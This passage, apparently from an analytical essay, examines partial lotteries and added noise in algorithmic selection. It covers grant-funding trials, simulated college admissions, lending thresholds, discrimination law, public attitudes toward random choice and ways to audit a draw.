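Noise also doesn't normally make chances proportional to claims. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) discusses Gumbel noise, which, as before, gives each person an exponential weight, exp(score/τ), where a larger τ means more noise. The odds between two people then depend on the difference between their scores, whereas in Broome's lottery they depend on the ratio. The table uses a τ of 0.577 so that the two methods give the same odds for the first pair.

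| Claims of two people | Stronger claimant's chance in a proportional lottery | Stronger claimant's chance with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 67% | 59% |
| 0.45 and 0.05 | 90% | 67% |

No amount of noise would make all three rows agree. An organisation can get chances proportional to the claims by adding Gumbel noise with τ = 1 to the logarithm of each claim, since exp(log c) is c. It would have to choose this deliberately, and a weighted draw is easier to explain.

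A bigger problem is that the score may not measure the claim. Suppose Ana and Bea both have a claim of 0.6, but a penalty for Bea's district lowers her score to 0.3. A lottery weighted by score gives Ana a 67% chance and Bea 33%. That is better for Bea than certain rejection, but she has half Ana's chance despite having an equal claim.

### What uncertainty adds

Jain and colleagues' second reason for lotteries is that nobody knows exactly how strong a person's claim is. In a standard US income data set, 95% of people share their recorded features with both high earners and low earners, so those features can't show which group a person belongs to. If a model ranks such people and an organisation always follows the ranking, the model's mistakes fall on the same people every time.

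They tested several lotteries on Swiss records from 2003. They assumed that people had a claim to job-search help if they would otherwise be unemployed for at least a year, and that there was room for a quarter of the people in the records. One lottery drew lots among people near the cutoff. Another used 11 versions of the model, each trained on half of the training data. People whom all 11 versions placed in the top quarter got help automatically, and everyone else's chance depended on how many versions placed them there. The table shows the percentage of selected people who stayed unemployed for at least a year.

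| Type of model | Places filled by lot | No lottery | Lottery near the cutoff | Lottery where models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 63.1 | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| Random forest | 32% | 64.3 | 63.7 | 64.1 |
| Decision tree | 74% | 62.9 | 58.9 | 61.5 |

With the random forest, the agency could fill almost a third of its places by lottery and lose only 0.2 percentage points. Jain and colleagues suggest that such a loss may not be real, given how uncertain the predictions are. These results concern how well the agency finds people who need help, but do not show whether a lottery narrows gaps between protected groups.

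Uncertainty by itself doesn't call for a lottery. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) proves that an organisation that can assign a probability to everything it is unsure of can always do at least as well without a lottery. A lottery's expected value is an average over the selections it might make, and an average cannot exceed the best of them. If one patient has a 51% chance of survival and another 49%, choosing the first saves slightly more lives on average. The case for drawing lots between them must rest on the second patient's claim to treatment or on doubts about the probabilities.

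The same paper develops a method, MERIT, for organisations with such doubts. It gives each candidate a range of plausible quality instead of a single score, for example from the lowest reviewer's mark to the highest. Suppose one candidate's range is 5 to 8, another's is 6 to 9, and there is one place. A funder that always picks the second candidate will be wrong every time if the first is better. If it tosses a coin, it has a 50% chance of picking the better one, whichever that is. MERIT sets each candidate's chance of selection to get the best result in the worst case. It also never selects a candidate ahead of someone whose whole range is higher.

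This confines chance to cases the assessment can't separate, which is an advantage over adding noise to everyone's score. But the ranges have to account for the relevant errors, including any bias the reviewers share. If every reviewer marks down applicants from one university, those applicants will have narrow ranges that are too low, and MERIT will give them no chance of selection.

### Rejected by every employer

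A single rejection may do little harm if other employers make their own judgements. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that the harm is greater when many institutions use the same system, because they may all reject the same people. According to a figure cited by Jain and colleagues, over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use one supplier of hiring software, HireVue. A supplier's customers can have different models, but their decisions may still be similar.

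Suppose three employers each interview 25 of the same 100 applicants. If all three use the same ranking, 25 people get three interviews each and 75 get none. If each employer holds a separate lottery among the 100 applicants, about 42 people get none. With ten employers holding separate lotteries, the number falls to about six.

These are pure lotteries, which ignore merit. Jain and colleagues simulated partial lotteries in which every decision-maker estimated people's claims with a little error. With more than two decision-makers, partial lotteries could reduce the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20% while lowering expected success by about 2%. The benefit depends on how claims are distributed and how many places there are.

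The draws also have to be independent. If a supplier adds noise to each applicant's score once and sends the same noisy score to every customer, the same people lose everywhere, though now partly by bad luck. Employers may already correct some of the concentration without a lottery, because someone with three job offers can accept only one, and the other two employers can then go down their lists. The argument for a lottery is stronger for interviews or grants, where one person can take several.

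### Keeping chances stable

Most research funders that use lotteries sort applications into three tiers. They fund the top tier, reject the bottom tier and draw lots with equal chances in the middle. This is easy to explain, but a tiny change in one review can move an application into a different tier. Goldberg and colleagues give an example with eight proposals and two grants, where the best proposal gets one grant and the next two each have a one-half chance of the other. If the fourth-best proposal gains one point and joins the draw, its chance rises from zero to one third, and the other two proposals' chances fall from one half to one third. In real review data from two computer science conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, changing one mark by one point could change an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points under existing lottery designs.

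Their alternative makes chances rise in a straight line with the score, up to certain selection and down to certain rejection:

chance = w × score + b, limited to between 0 and 1

The funder chooses the slope w and then sets b so that the chances add up to the number of grants. With two grants, a slope of 2 and scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, b is −0.6 and the chances are 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%. If a score changes slightly, everyone's chance changes only slightly.

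This is close to the form of individual fairness that Dwork and colleagues proposed, and earlier work had shown that the straight-line rule loses the least quality for a given limit on how differently it treats similar people. The bank that drew each applicant's repayment threshold between 0.7 and 0.9 used the same kind of rule, but without a limit on places. Adding Gumbel noise also keeps chances stable, but Goldberg and colleagues' upper bound on the loss of quality is higher for this method, and the gap grows with the number of candidates. Like the straight-line rule, Gumbel noise does not correct bias in the scores.

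### Fair chances and unequal results

A lottery is fair beforehand, because everyone with an equal claim has an equal chance, but its result is unequal. If two patients draw lots for one kidney, only one of them gets it. Groups can also end up with unequal shares. If ten places are drawn by lot among the members of two large groups of equal size, each group gets five on average, but in about 11% of draws one group gets eight or more. An organisation can prevent this by holding a separate draw for five places in each group, but then it must know which group each person belongs to.

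Such swings may matter more if success helps people succeed again. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a model with two identical groups, where every person is either a "high" or a "low" type. A college gives priority to high types and treats the groups proportionally. People who attend usually become or remain high types, while those who don't usually become or remain low types. The next generation starts with the resulting mix of types.

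In the basic version, the groups are equal on average over the long run, but chance repeatedly creates temporary gaps between them. With places for a tenth of the population and 100 people in each group, the largest gap in the share of high types over 100 generations was typically about 10 percentage points. With ten people in each group, it was close to 20 points, the most that the number of places would normally allow. The gaps are much smaller in large populations.

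The second version gives a small advantage to people who miss out on college but belong to the group that is currently ahead, for instance because successful members help them find work. The gap then becomes permanent, even though the groups started equal. In a more detailed simulation, a boost averaging 0.06 standard deviations of initial ability gave the leading group about 60% of college places.

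In Pokharel and colleagues' model, a college selects people by a fixed rule and chance affects only what happens to them afterwards, so the model does not simulate a lottery. It does show that lasting inequality can arise between groups that start out identical and are treated identically. Jain and colleagues argue that weighted lotteries can help when early success brings later success, because fewer people miss out every time. The two results are compatible, since spreading opportunities among more individuals does not guarantee that both groups get an equal share.

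### What a draw leaves in place

An organisation that uses a lottery usually decides first who may enter it. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people who could apply for 105 places. In group A, 60% apply and half of the applicants pass a quality check. In group B, 40% apply and 30% of them pass. That leaves 300 people from A and 120 from B in the draw, each with a one in four chance. On average, 75 places go to A and 30 to B. B's selection rate is 0.4 times A's even though the draw treats all entrants equally, because the ratios of B's rate to A's at the two earlier steps (0.67 for applying and 0.6 for passing the check) multiply.

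The running example, with 400 places for 2,000 people, shows how much the entry requirement matters.

| Who enters the draw | Places for A | Places for B | Selection-rate ratio | Average score of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the top 400 win) | 268 | 132 | 0.49 | 1.19 |
| Everyone above 0 | 247 | 153 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Everyone above −1 | 220 | 180 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Everyone | 200 | 200 | 1.00 | −0.25 |

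A draw among everyone who scores above 0 has almost the same effect as noise with a standard deviation of 1, which gave B 151 places and an average score of 0.79. To pass the four-fifths test, the draw must be open to about three quarters of all applicants. A cautious partial lottery has very little effect. If the top 200 applicants are guaranteed places and the next 400 draw lots for the other 200, B's total rises only from 132 to 136.

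Employers have used a similar idea called banding, which treats test scores within a certain range as equivalent. An employer may choose within a band at random or by some other criterion. Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg describe banding as an alternative to strict top-down hiring, meant to account for both a test's usefulness and its adverse impact. *Evaluating the Logical Critique of Banding* discusses the objection that bands ignore large differences inside them and treat tiny differences at their edges as meaningful. It accepts the point but notes that many other decision systems have the same inconsistency. Three-tier grant lotteries are an example.

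Psychologists were comparing banding with strict ranking in simulations by 1991, when *A Monte Carlo examination of banding and rank order methods* appeared. *Modeling the effects of banding in personnel selection* (1995) found that the make-up of the applicant pool influenced who was hired considerably more than the details of the selection system did. It also found that differences between the groups' averages and spreads mattered more than whether the employer gave preference to one group. This agrees with the arithmetic above, where a random choice within a narrow band can do little about a large difference in scores.

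In the 1990s Chicago gave fire department applicants a written test and then hired at random from those who scored 89 or higher. The draw could not favour anyone by race, but Black applicants were much less likely to reach 89. In *Lewis v. City of Chicago*, the city accepted that the cutoff had a severe adverse impact and argued that it was justified. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that applicants could challenge the city each time it used the resulting list, not only when it first adopted the cutoff. Choosing at random above the cutoff did not remove the legal problem with the cutoff itself.

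### Simulated college lotteries

Supporters of lotteries for selective US colleges often propose a minimum grade or test score followed by a random draw. Dominique Baker and Michael Bastedo (2022) simulated this using two national surveys of school pupils. They based the minimums on the marks of students already at selective colleges and repeated each draw 1,000 times. The table shows percentages from the newer survey, which followed pupils who were ninth graders in 2009. The "lower" and "higher" minimums are the 25th and 50th percentiles among students at colleges that were at least moderately selective.

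| Students | Black | Latino | Women | Family income up to $35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At moderately or highly selective colleges | 6 | 13 | 53 | 12 |
| At highly selective colleges only | 5 | 17 | 44 | 16 |
| Eligible by test score, lower minimum | 5 | 11 | 49 | 14 |
| Eligible by school grades, higher minimum | 4 | 10 | 64 | 14 |
| Eligible by both, lower minimums | 3 | 10 | 54 | 10 |
| Eligible by both, higher minimums | 1 | 9 | 52 | 9 |

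Requiring both good grades and a good test score reduced the share of Black students most. A draw based on grades alone would admit far fewer men, who made up about a third of the class in some simulated years. Baker and Bastedo conclude that low-income students would also lose heavily from most lotteries. Their figures are more mixed, since two of the pools above contain a slightly higher share of low-income students than the broader group of colleges does. A separate draw within each income band made classes more economically diverse but did not raise the shares of Black and Latino students.

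The simulations assume that every eligible pupil takes part and that nobody changes their behaviour. A real lottery might attract different applicants or lead more people to retake the test. The baseline also dates from a period when many colleges could still consider race in admissions, which the Supreme Court largely ended in 2023. A lottery might compare better with current admissions, but the eligible pool would still limit its effect.

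### What happened when research funders drew lots

The clearest evidence on the draw itself comes from NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025). NERC, which funds environmental research in the United Kingdom, replaced two grant schemes with one that funds the highest-rated proposals and draws lots among those just below. It compared 605 applications from before the change with 605 from after. It also calculated the other results the draw could have produced from the same ratings, which makes it possible to separate the luck of the draw from everything else that changed. The table shows approximate differences in award rates, in percentage points.

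| Group with the higher award rate | Old schemes | New scheme, with a typical draw | New scheme, actual draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men over women | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| White applicants over others | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| People declaring no disability over those declaring one | 15 | 8 | 7 |

All three differences were smaller after the change, but much of the improvement for women and ethnic minorities was luck. A typical draw would have left the difference between men and women no smaller than before. Chance could also have produced changes of this size, partly because few applicants declared a disability or belonged to an ethnic minority. NERC then considered a draw among all fundable proposals, including the best. Even that could have done little to reduce the differences, because a lottery cannot undo bias in the ratings used to decide who enters it.

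A draw can help if it replaces a step that works against a group. From 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, used a partial lottery for risky research ideas. In each round, a jury picked 15 to 20 proposals, and the foundation drew the same number again from all the eligible ones. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that women's share of approved proposals rose from one in six to one in four, in line with their share of applicants. The explanation given is that the draw helped early-career researchers, a larger share of whom are women. But if the jury had still chosen women one time in six, and women made up a quarter of those in the draw, their overall share would have been only about 21%. Part of the rise therefore probably had another cause, and more women did apply in the final rounds.

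At the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, most of the change was in who applied. Since 2022 it has awarded its small research grants by lottery among applications that pass a quality check. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. Their share of applications rose from 13% to 19%, so the two-point gap between the shares remained. Black researchers' share rose from 2% to 3% of awards and from 3% to 4% of applications. Because the draw is random, any lasting disadvantage after applying must arise at the quality check, which about 60% of applicants pass.

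The lottery may have caused the change in applications. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…*, compared the small grants with two of the academy's fellowship schemes before and after 2022. If something had made all the academy's funding more attractive to Asian researchers, their applications to the fellowships should have risen too. They found that the switch brought roughly 500 extra applicants a year, with an especially large rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it assumes that applications to the small grants would otherwise have followed the same trend as those to the fellowships, which attract people at particular career stages.

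The Freiraum programme, run by a German foundation for innovation in higher education, holds a lottery before peer review. Applicants send a short outline, and only the winners write a full proposal for review. In 2024 the foundation received 6,033 outlines, invited 500 full proposals and funded 152 projects. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) compares the first two lottery years with 2022, when the programme reviewed proposals on a first-come, first-served basis.

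| Year | Method | Women among applicants | Women among those funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | First come, first served | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| 2023 | Lottery first | 44.7% | 46.6% |
| 2024 | Lottery first | 45.1% | 47.4% |

About half of the increase in women's share of funded projects was already present among the applicants. A random draw from a pool that is 45% women produces winners who are 45% women on average, so the draw could explain the rest only by chance. Women may also have done better in peer review in the later years. With 152 funded projects, the margin of error on women's share is about plus or minus eight percentage points.

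The first-come, first-served rule also makes 2022 an unusual baseline. It favors people who can drop other work and write quickly, which may be harder for those with children or insecure jobs. When the foundation introduced the lottery, it dropped this rule and asked for a much shorter first application. Luebber and colleagues suggest that the short outline lowers the barrier to applying. If so, a funder might attract as many women by asking for short outlines and having reviewers choose among them, without a lottery.

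## Objections to deciding people's cases by chance

Even if adding noise narrowed the gap between groups with drawbacks the organisation could accept, someone refused because of the noise could still object that an identical applicant succeeded, or that nobody could explain the refusal. These objections are about how the organisation treats an individual, so a smaller gap between groups does not resolve them.

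### Identical applicants, different results

When two candidates with identical records get separate random draws, one can succeed while the other fails, and the one who fails can't find the reason in either record.

An organisation can avoid this by making one random draw that applies to everybody. The bank that drew a separate repayment threshold between 0.7 and 0.9 for each applicant could instead draw one threshold each morning and use it all day.

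| Threshold drawn | Chance | Who gets a loan | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.74 | 20% | Everyone | 0 points |
| 0.74 to 0.86 | 60% | Northerners only | 60 points |
| 0.86 to 0.90 | 20% | Nobody | 0 points |

If the bank randomly moves the threshold for everyone each day, identical people who apply on the same day get the same answer. A northerner still has an 80% chance of a loan and a southerner 20%, and the average gap is still 36 points. But on most days the gap is 60 points, as it was without noise, and on one day in five the bank makes no loans. The method also doesn't help when places are limited, because moving the threshold for everyone doesn't change the ranking.

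The best reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that fixed models are arbitrary too. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained ten versions of a model that predicts how US high school students will perform. They used the same data each time and changed only the random seed, the number that starts the random steps in training. The versions were about equally accurate and mostly agreed about each student. Long and colleagues then applied a fairness method to every version. Error rates then differed less between groups and accuracy fell slightly, but the versions now agreed about only roughly half the students, and for another 20% the prediction had become comparable to a coin toss.

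The same thing happened with Brazilian college entrance exams. Fairness methods cut the average difference in error rates between racial groups from 28 points to 4, while accuracy fell from 67% to 66%. Under two of the methods, scores varied less than before for the more stable half of the students and much more for the other half. A third method produced models that agreed on 90% of students, so fairness methods don't have to make scores much less stable for some students.

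Adding a fairness condition can increase disagreement between equally accurate models. Long and colleagues explain this with a model that has one feature and one threshold. One threshold makes the fewest errors, but it violates the fairness condition. Once the designer rules it out, two others tie for best. They are equally accurate and equally fair, but people who score between them get a different answer depending on which one the designer picks. In the worst case, m models that each make errors about a share ε of people can disagree about a share mε of people, even if every model is equally accurate for all groups, so twenty models with 5% error rates could between them disagree about everyone.

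Real models disagree less than that, but still a lot. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that, in the COMPAS reoffending data, the choice between similarly good models could change the prediction for 44% of people with linear models and 69% with decision trees.

For one person making one application, open and hidden randomness give the same chance of acceptance. If half of the equally good models would accept Ana, she has a 50% chance whether the organisation happens to train one of them or tosses a coin. But when the randomness is hidden in the choice of model, a model that rejects Ana today will reject her again next year, and at every employer that uses it. The rejection also looks like a judgement of her abilities. An open draw can give her another chance, and the organisation can tell her about the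 draw.

This is a reason to prefer a declared lottery to an accident of training, but it does not support adding noise to a single model. The organisation would keep the accident of the seed and add a second source of luck. It could instead remove most of the first one. Long and colleagues averaged the scores of several fair models, and needed 17 on the high school data and 30 on the Brazilian data to bring the variation back to its level before the fairness method. Differences between groups stayed small. They also prove that two separate averages of m models will differ by ν or more about a given person with a probability of at most

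4 × exp(−ν²m / 2)

The guarantee is much more conservative than the experimental results, requiring 877 models to bring the probability of a ten-point difference below 5%. An organisation that wants to be honest about uncertainty could average its models and then draw lots among the people whose cases are still close.

### Applying again

If each application brings a fresh draw with a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n applications is

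1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A southerner with a 20% chance of getting a loan on each application has a 49% chance of being approved at least once in three applications, 67% in five and 89% in ten. A northerner with an 80% chance on each application reaches 96% in two.

This can help or hurt the disadvantaged group, depending on who reapplies. The table uses the bank's separate draws, with 80% of group A and 20% of group B living in the north.

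| | One application each | Everyone tries up to five times | Only A tries up to five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in A | 68.0% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Approved in B | 32.0% | 73.8% | 32.0% |
| Gap | 36.0 points | 19.6 points | 61.4 points |

If everyone is equally persistent in reapplying, the gap narrows further, but the bank ends up lending to most of the people its model classifies as bad risks, and its profit per 100 applicants from each district falls from 18 units to about 10. If only members of A reapply, the gap is slightly wider than the 60 points the bank started with, so the noise has not made lending fairer.

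Applying repeatedly costs money. Suppose a loan is worth $1,000 to the applicant, and each application costs $150 in fees and lost wages and has a 20% chance of success. Another try is always worth the $150, because it brings $200 on average. But it takes five tries on average to succeed, which cost $750, and somebody with only $150 to spare can make just one.

The obvious remedy is for the bank to store each applicant's random threshold and reuse it whenever that person applies. Someone with a threshold of 0.87 would then fail every time with a score of 0.86, but would succeed if their score rose to 0.88. The bank has to tie the threshold to the person rather than the record. If software generated it from the record, an applicant could get a new threshold by changing their stated income by a dollar.

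Fixing the draw makes bad luck last, which gives up one advantage of open randomness over a fixed model. A new draw every year would be a compromise, giving the southerner a 67% chance of at least one approval over five years. Fixing the draw also requires the bank to keep data on people it has refused. And a bank can't stop people from applying elsewhere, so applicants with the time to approach ten lenders would keep much of their advantage unless the lenders shared their draws, in which case the same people would lose the draw at every lender.

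### Explaining a refusal

In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. It entitles refused applicants to the specific principal reasons for the decision. It isn't enough for a lender to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons help applicants find errors in their records and learn what to improve.

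Adding noise to the features can make the usual reasons for a refusal false. If the income cutoff is $45,850, the applicant who earns $46,000 has a 1.1% chance, under Automunge's default settings, of being refused because the software moved the income below the cutoff. The applicant's real income was high enough, so "income too low" would be untrue, and the true reason would be that the lender changed the figure at random.

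Refusals are easier to explain when the noise is in the threshold. The bank lends to everyone who scores 0.9 or more, so it can truthfully tell each refused applicant what kept their score below 0.9. For a southerner with a 20% chance of a loan, this is most of the explanation. For a northerner with an 80% chance, it explains why there was any risk of refusal, but the random draw decided the refusal. It is unclear whether "you lost a random draw" would satisfy Regulation B as a specific reason. That reason would be accurate, but it would give the applicant nothing to correct.

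Lenders that use fixed models face a milder form of this problem. Meyer and colleagues describe an argument by Black and others that a bank will struggle to justify refusing a loan if an equally accurate model would have approved it. But the bank can still truthfully say which features counted against the applicant in its own model.

European law entitles people to more. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it permits such decisions under a contract or with consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Other articles entitle people to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that this means an intelligible account of the procedure actually applied to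 the person's data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that an organisation might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

A bank that stores its random draws could tell a rejected applicant exactly what score would have been enough, for example 0.87 when the applicant scored 0.86. If the bank makes a fresh draw each time, it can only say how a different score would have changed the applicant's chance of approval.

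The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk system, such as one used for credit scoring or recruitment, played in a decision. This right was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main duties for high-risk systems and rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. Neither proposal would make it easier to explain a decision that depended on a random number.

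Appeals raise a further difficulty. If a successful appeal leads to a new draw, appealing is just another way to reapply. If a human reviewer decides appeals on merit, only people who appeal are judged on merit rather than by chance. The consistent policy is to let people challenge their score and how the draw was conducted, but not its result. Research funders that draw lots among good proposals can do this fairly easily, because "your proposal qualified and we did not draw it" is a true and complete explanation. An automated lender in Europe may not be able to, if the right to contest the decision covers the result as well as the procedure.

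### Discrimination law

Title VII, the US statute on employment discrimination, forbids employers to adjust test scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter test results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Group-blind noise follows one rule for everybody, so it appears to comply, but group-dependent noise does not. For example, if an employer applied Teague's correction to a test with race or sex as the protected column, that attribute would help determine each person's altered score.

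The reason for adding noise may matter as much as its form. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that even a race-neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. In the example with 400 places, noise moved 19 places from group A to group B. On this view, members of group A could claim that the employer discriminated against them, and a memo describing the noise as a way to narrow a racial gap would support their claim.

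The opinion relies partly on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the 2009 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven after its fire department discarded a promotion exam because white firefighters had outperformed others. On neutral measures, the opinion also cites Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the court's refusal to hear a case, but that dissent is not a ruling. An employer would face less legal risk if it set the noise before anyone took the test and did so because the test is imprecise. Adjusting the noise until the figures for each race looked right would resemble what New Haven did.

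A separate issue is whether the law could push an employer towards adding noise to its predictions. A claim of disparate impact, which concerns practices that disadvantage a group whatever the employer's intention, has three steps. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

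Noise is a weak candidate for that alternative. In the 400-place example, it cut both the gap and the benefit of selecting by score by 28%. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, an alternative must serve the employer's aims equally well, including on cost, and the claimant loses if the alternative's effectiveness is reasonably debatable. A lottery among candidates whom the test can't separate has a better chance of meeting this standard. Jain and colleagues filled 32% of places by lot with almost no loss. But they did not measure gaps between groups, and a random choice among people with similar scores usually moves few places from one group to another. The forms of randomization that lose little enough to count as equally effective are therefore likely to reduce the disparity least.

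Someone could also challenge the use of noise itself. At a very lenient fixed threshold, noise widens the gap between the groups' selection rates and lowers their ratio. An employer would then have to explain how a random number relates to the job. In the earlier example, the ratio fell only from 0.95 to 0.93, well above four-fifths, so a claim would probably fail because the effect is too small.

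Federal policy has moved sharply against disparate-impact claims. The Justice Department says the June 2026 opinion helps implement Executive Order 14281, which rejected much of disparate-impact liability. The opinion treats aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores as presumptively job-related, so employers that use them would usually pass the second step, and the claim would depend on the third. The opinion does not cover age claims, and private and state-law claims remain possible. The EEOC's plan to rescind its selection guidelines is also limited, since other agencies' use of them would not change, according to the agency's abstract as reported by the National Law Review.

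Credit law has changed more directly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B in April 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new version removes the "effects test" and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. It also stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programmes. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, effective 21 July.

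Two lawsuits now challenge the CFPB's April changes to its ECOA rule. The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations in Massachusetts filed the second on 29 October (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict rules of their own, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*, so a national lender still has some reason to look for less discriminatory methods, but is under much less federal pressure. The April changes leave the duty to give reasons in place.

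EU law still prohibits indirect discrimination. Under the directives on racial equality and employment, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A claimant could argue that a strict ranking is unnecessary if a partial lottery would do nearly as well. The organisation would reply that a lottery serves its aim less well, and the dispute would depend on the same trade-off between accuracy and the gap between groups.

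### What people think of random choice

Meyer and colleagues surveyed US adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They used 358 responses. Each participant read about one of eight decisions:

- access to a preventive health plan;
- job probation based on monitoring of employees;
- detection of tumours in medical images;
- tax audits;
- airline seat upgrades;
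- moving passengers off an overfull flight;
- early access to an app with discounts;
- removal of fake or spam reviews.

Participants learned that two AI systems agreed with human experts equally often but sometimes disagreed with each other. They then made eight choices between pairs of methods for settling those disagreements. The options were to ask a human expert, train a more complex model, keep the original model's answer, choose at random, or default to the good or the bad outcome for the person. Not every scenario offered the good default. Some options had a small extra cost, such as $5 on an air ticket.

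Participants chose the human expert in 79.5% of the pairs that included one, and random choice in 27.9% of the pairs that included it. Random choice was significantly less popular than every other option except giving everyone the bad outcome. People even preferred keeping one model's answer and ignoring the disagreement. Meyer and colleagues point out that someone who meets the system only once has no mathematical reason for that preference, and suggest that people may value a fixed model because it is predictable or accountable. They also wonder whether people think, because machine learning is involved, that a best answer exists and a lottery is too crude.

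Random choice was about 11 points more popular when the decision gave a reward than when it imposed a penalty. It also seemed more popular in low-stakes cases, but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. When asked for their own ideas before seeing the list, participants often suggested a random choice for seat upgrades and occasionally for tax audits and overfull flights. More than 80% mentioned a human decision for tumours, job probation and the health plan.

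This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes noise will make a system look fairer. However, nobody told the participants that randomness might help a disadvantaged group or satisfy equal claims. They were also choosing a way to settle disagreements between two models, which differs from a lottery among people who all qualify. Learning about the disagreements did not significantly change how fair they thought the system was overall. On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings of its outcomes fell by 0.12, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use rose by 0.13.

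What people do can also differ from what they say about hypothetical cases. The British Academy attracted roughly 500 more applicants a year after it introduced its lottery. The lottery allocated small grants among applicants who had passed a quality check, and applicants may have preferred it to another round of expert judgement.

Human review, the popular alternative, also has limits. It is expensive if models disagree about a large share of cases, and human experts disagree with each other. Meyer and colleagues add that systems that leave difficult cases undecided often have no plan for them, so an undecided loan application may in effect become a refusal.

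### Checking the draw

A random draw can hide favouritism, because no single result looks suspicious. Suppose an official wants to help a friend who has a 20% chance of success. If the official can run the draw ten times in private and keep the best result, the friend's chance rises to 89%, the same as if the friend had applied ten times with a new draw each time.

Statistics can't detect an official who secretly approves a few friends. If 1,000 people each have a 40% chance of success, the number of successes will typically vary by about 15 either side of 400. Approving ten friends adds only six successes on average, since about four of them would have succeeded anyway. If the number of places is fixed, the total won't change.

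An outsider therefore has to be able to check each draw. This takes four steps, and the organisation must complete the first three before anyone knows the random number:

1. The organisation fixes the list of applicants, their chances and the formula that will turn a random number into results.
2. It publishes a cryptographic hash of these, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file.
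3. It names a future public event that will supply the random number, such as a national lottery on a given date.
4. After the event, it runs the formula once and gives each applicant their own entry.

Each applicant can then recompute their result, and an auditor with the confidential list can recompute everyone's. The official can no longer rerun the draw, because there is only one public number.

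A lender that decides within seconds can't wait for a public event to supply a random number. It could instead publish the hash of a secret key at the start of the year, combine the key with a number chosen by each applicant, and give the key to an auditor at the end of the year. Because the lender commits to the key before it sees the applicants' numbers, it can't choose a key to suit a friend, though a friend who knew the key could choose a number that gave a good result. Ordinary noise software doesn't prevent this kind of favouritism unless the organisation records the random numbers it uses and the order in which it uses them.

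Open records can expose honest mistakes as well as fraud. In the 1969 US draft lottery, which called up young men with low numbers first, officials drew birthdays from a container they had not mixed properly. December birthdays received an average number of about 122 and January birthdays about 201, when a fair draw would average 183.5 for each month. Statisticians could show the pattern because the results were public. Hidden software is harder to check. Eddie Tipton, the security director of an association that ran lotteries for many US states, wrote code that made the winning numbers predictable on certain dates.

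Even a perfect audit of the draw doesn't check the scores that go into it. An official could help a friend by raising their score from 0.74 to 0.90 before the list closes, without tampering with the draw.

### When an error helps nobody

When two patients draw lots for one kidney, one patient's loss is the other's gain, but a false diagnosis caused by random noise harms one patient without helping another. Suppose treating a healthy person causes one unit of harm and missing a disease causes nine. A doctor should then treat anyone whose probability of having the disease is above 10%. For a patient at 30%, the expected harm is 0.7 units with treatment and 2.7 without it. If noise reverses the decision to treat one time in five, the expected harm rises from 0.7 to 1.1 units.

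A defender could answer that noise mostly affects close cases, where the decision matters less. This is true at 10%, where the expected harm is 0.9 units either way. But a doctor who is unsure can usually do better than choose at random. Noriega-Campero and colleagues describe a hospital that takes a patient's vital signs, then orders laboratory tests and specialist opinions until the diagnosis is clear enough. To them, fairness means diagnoses of similar quality for everyone, which may require more tests for some patients than for others. Random errors lower the quality of diagnoses for all patients.

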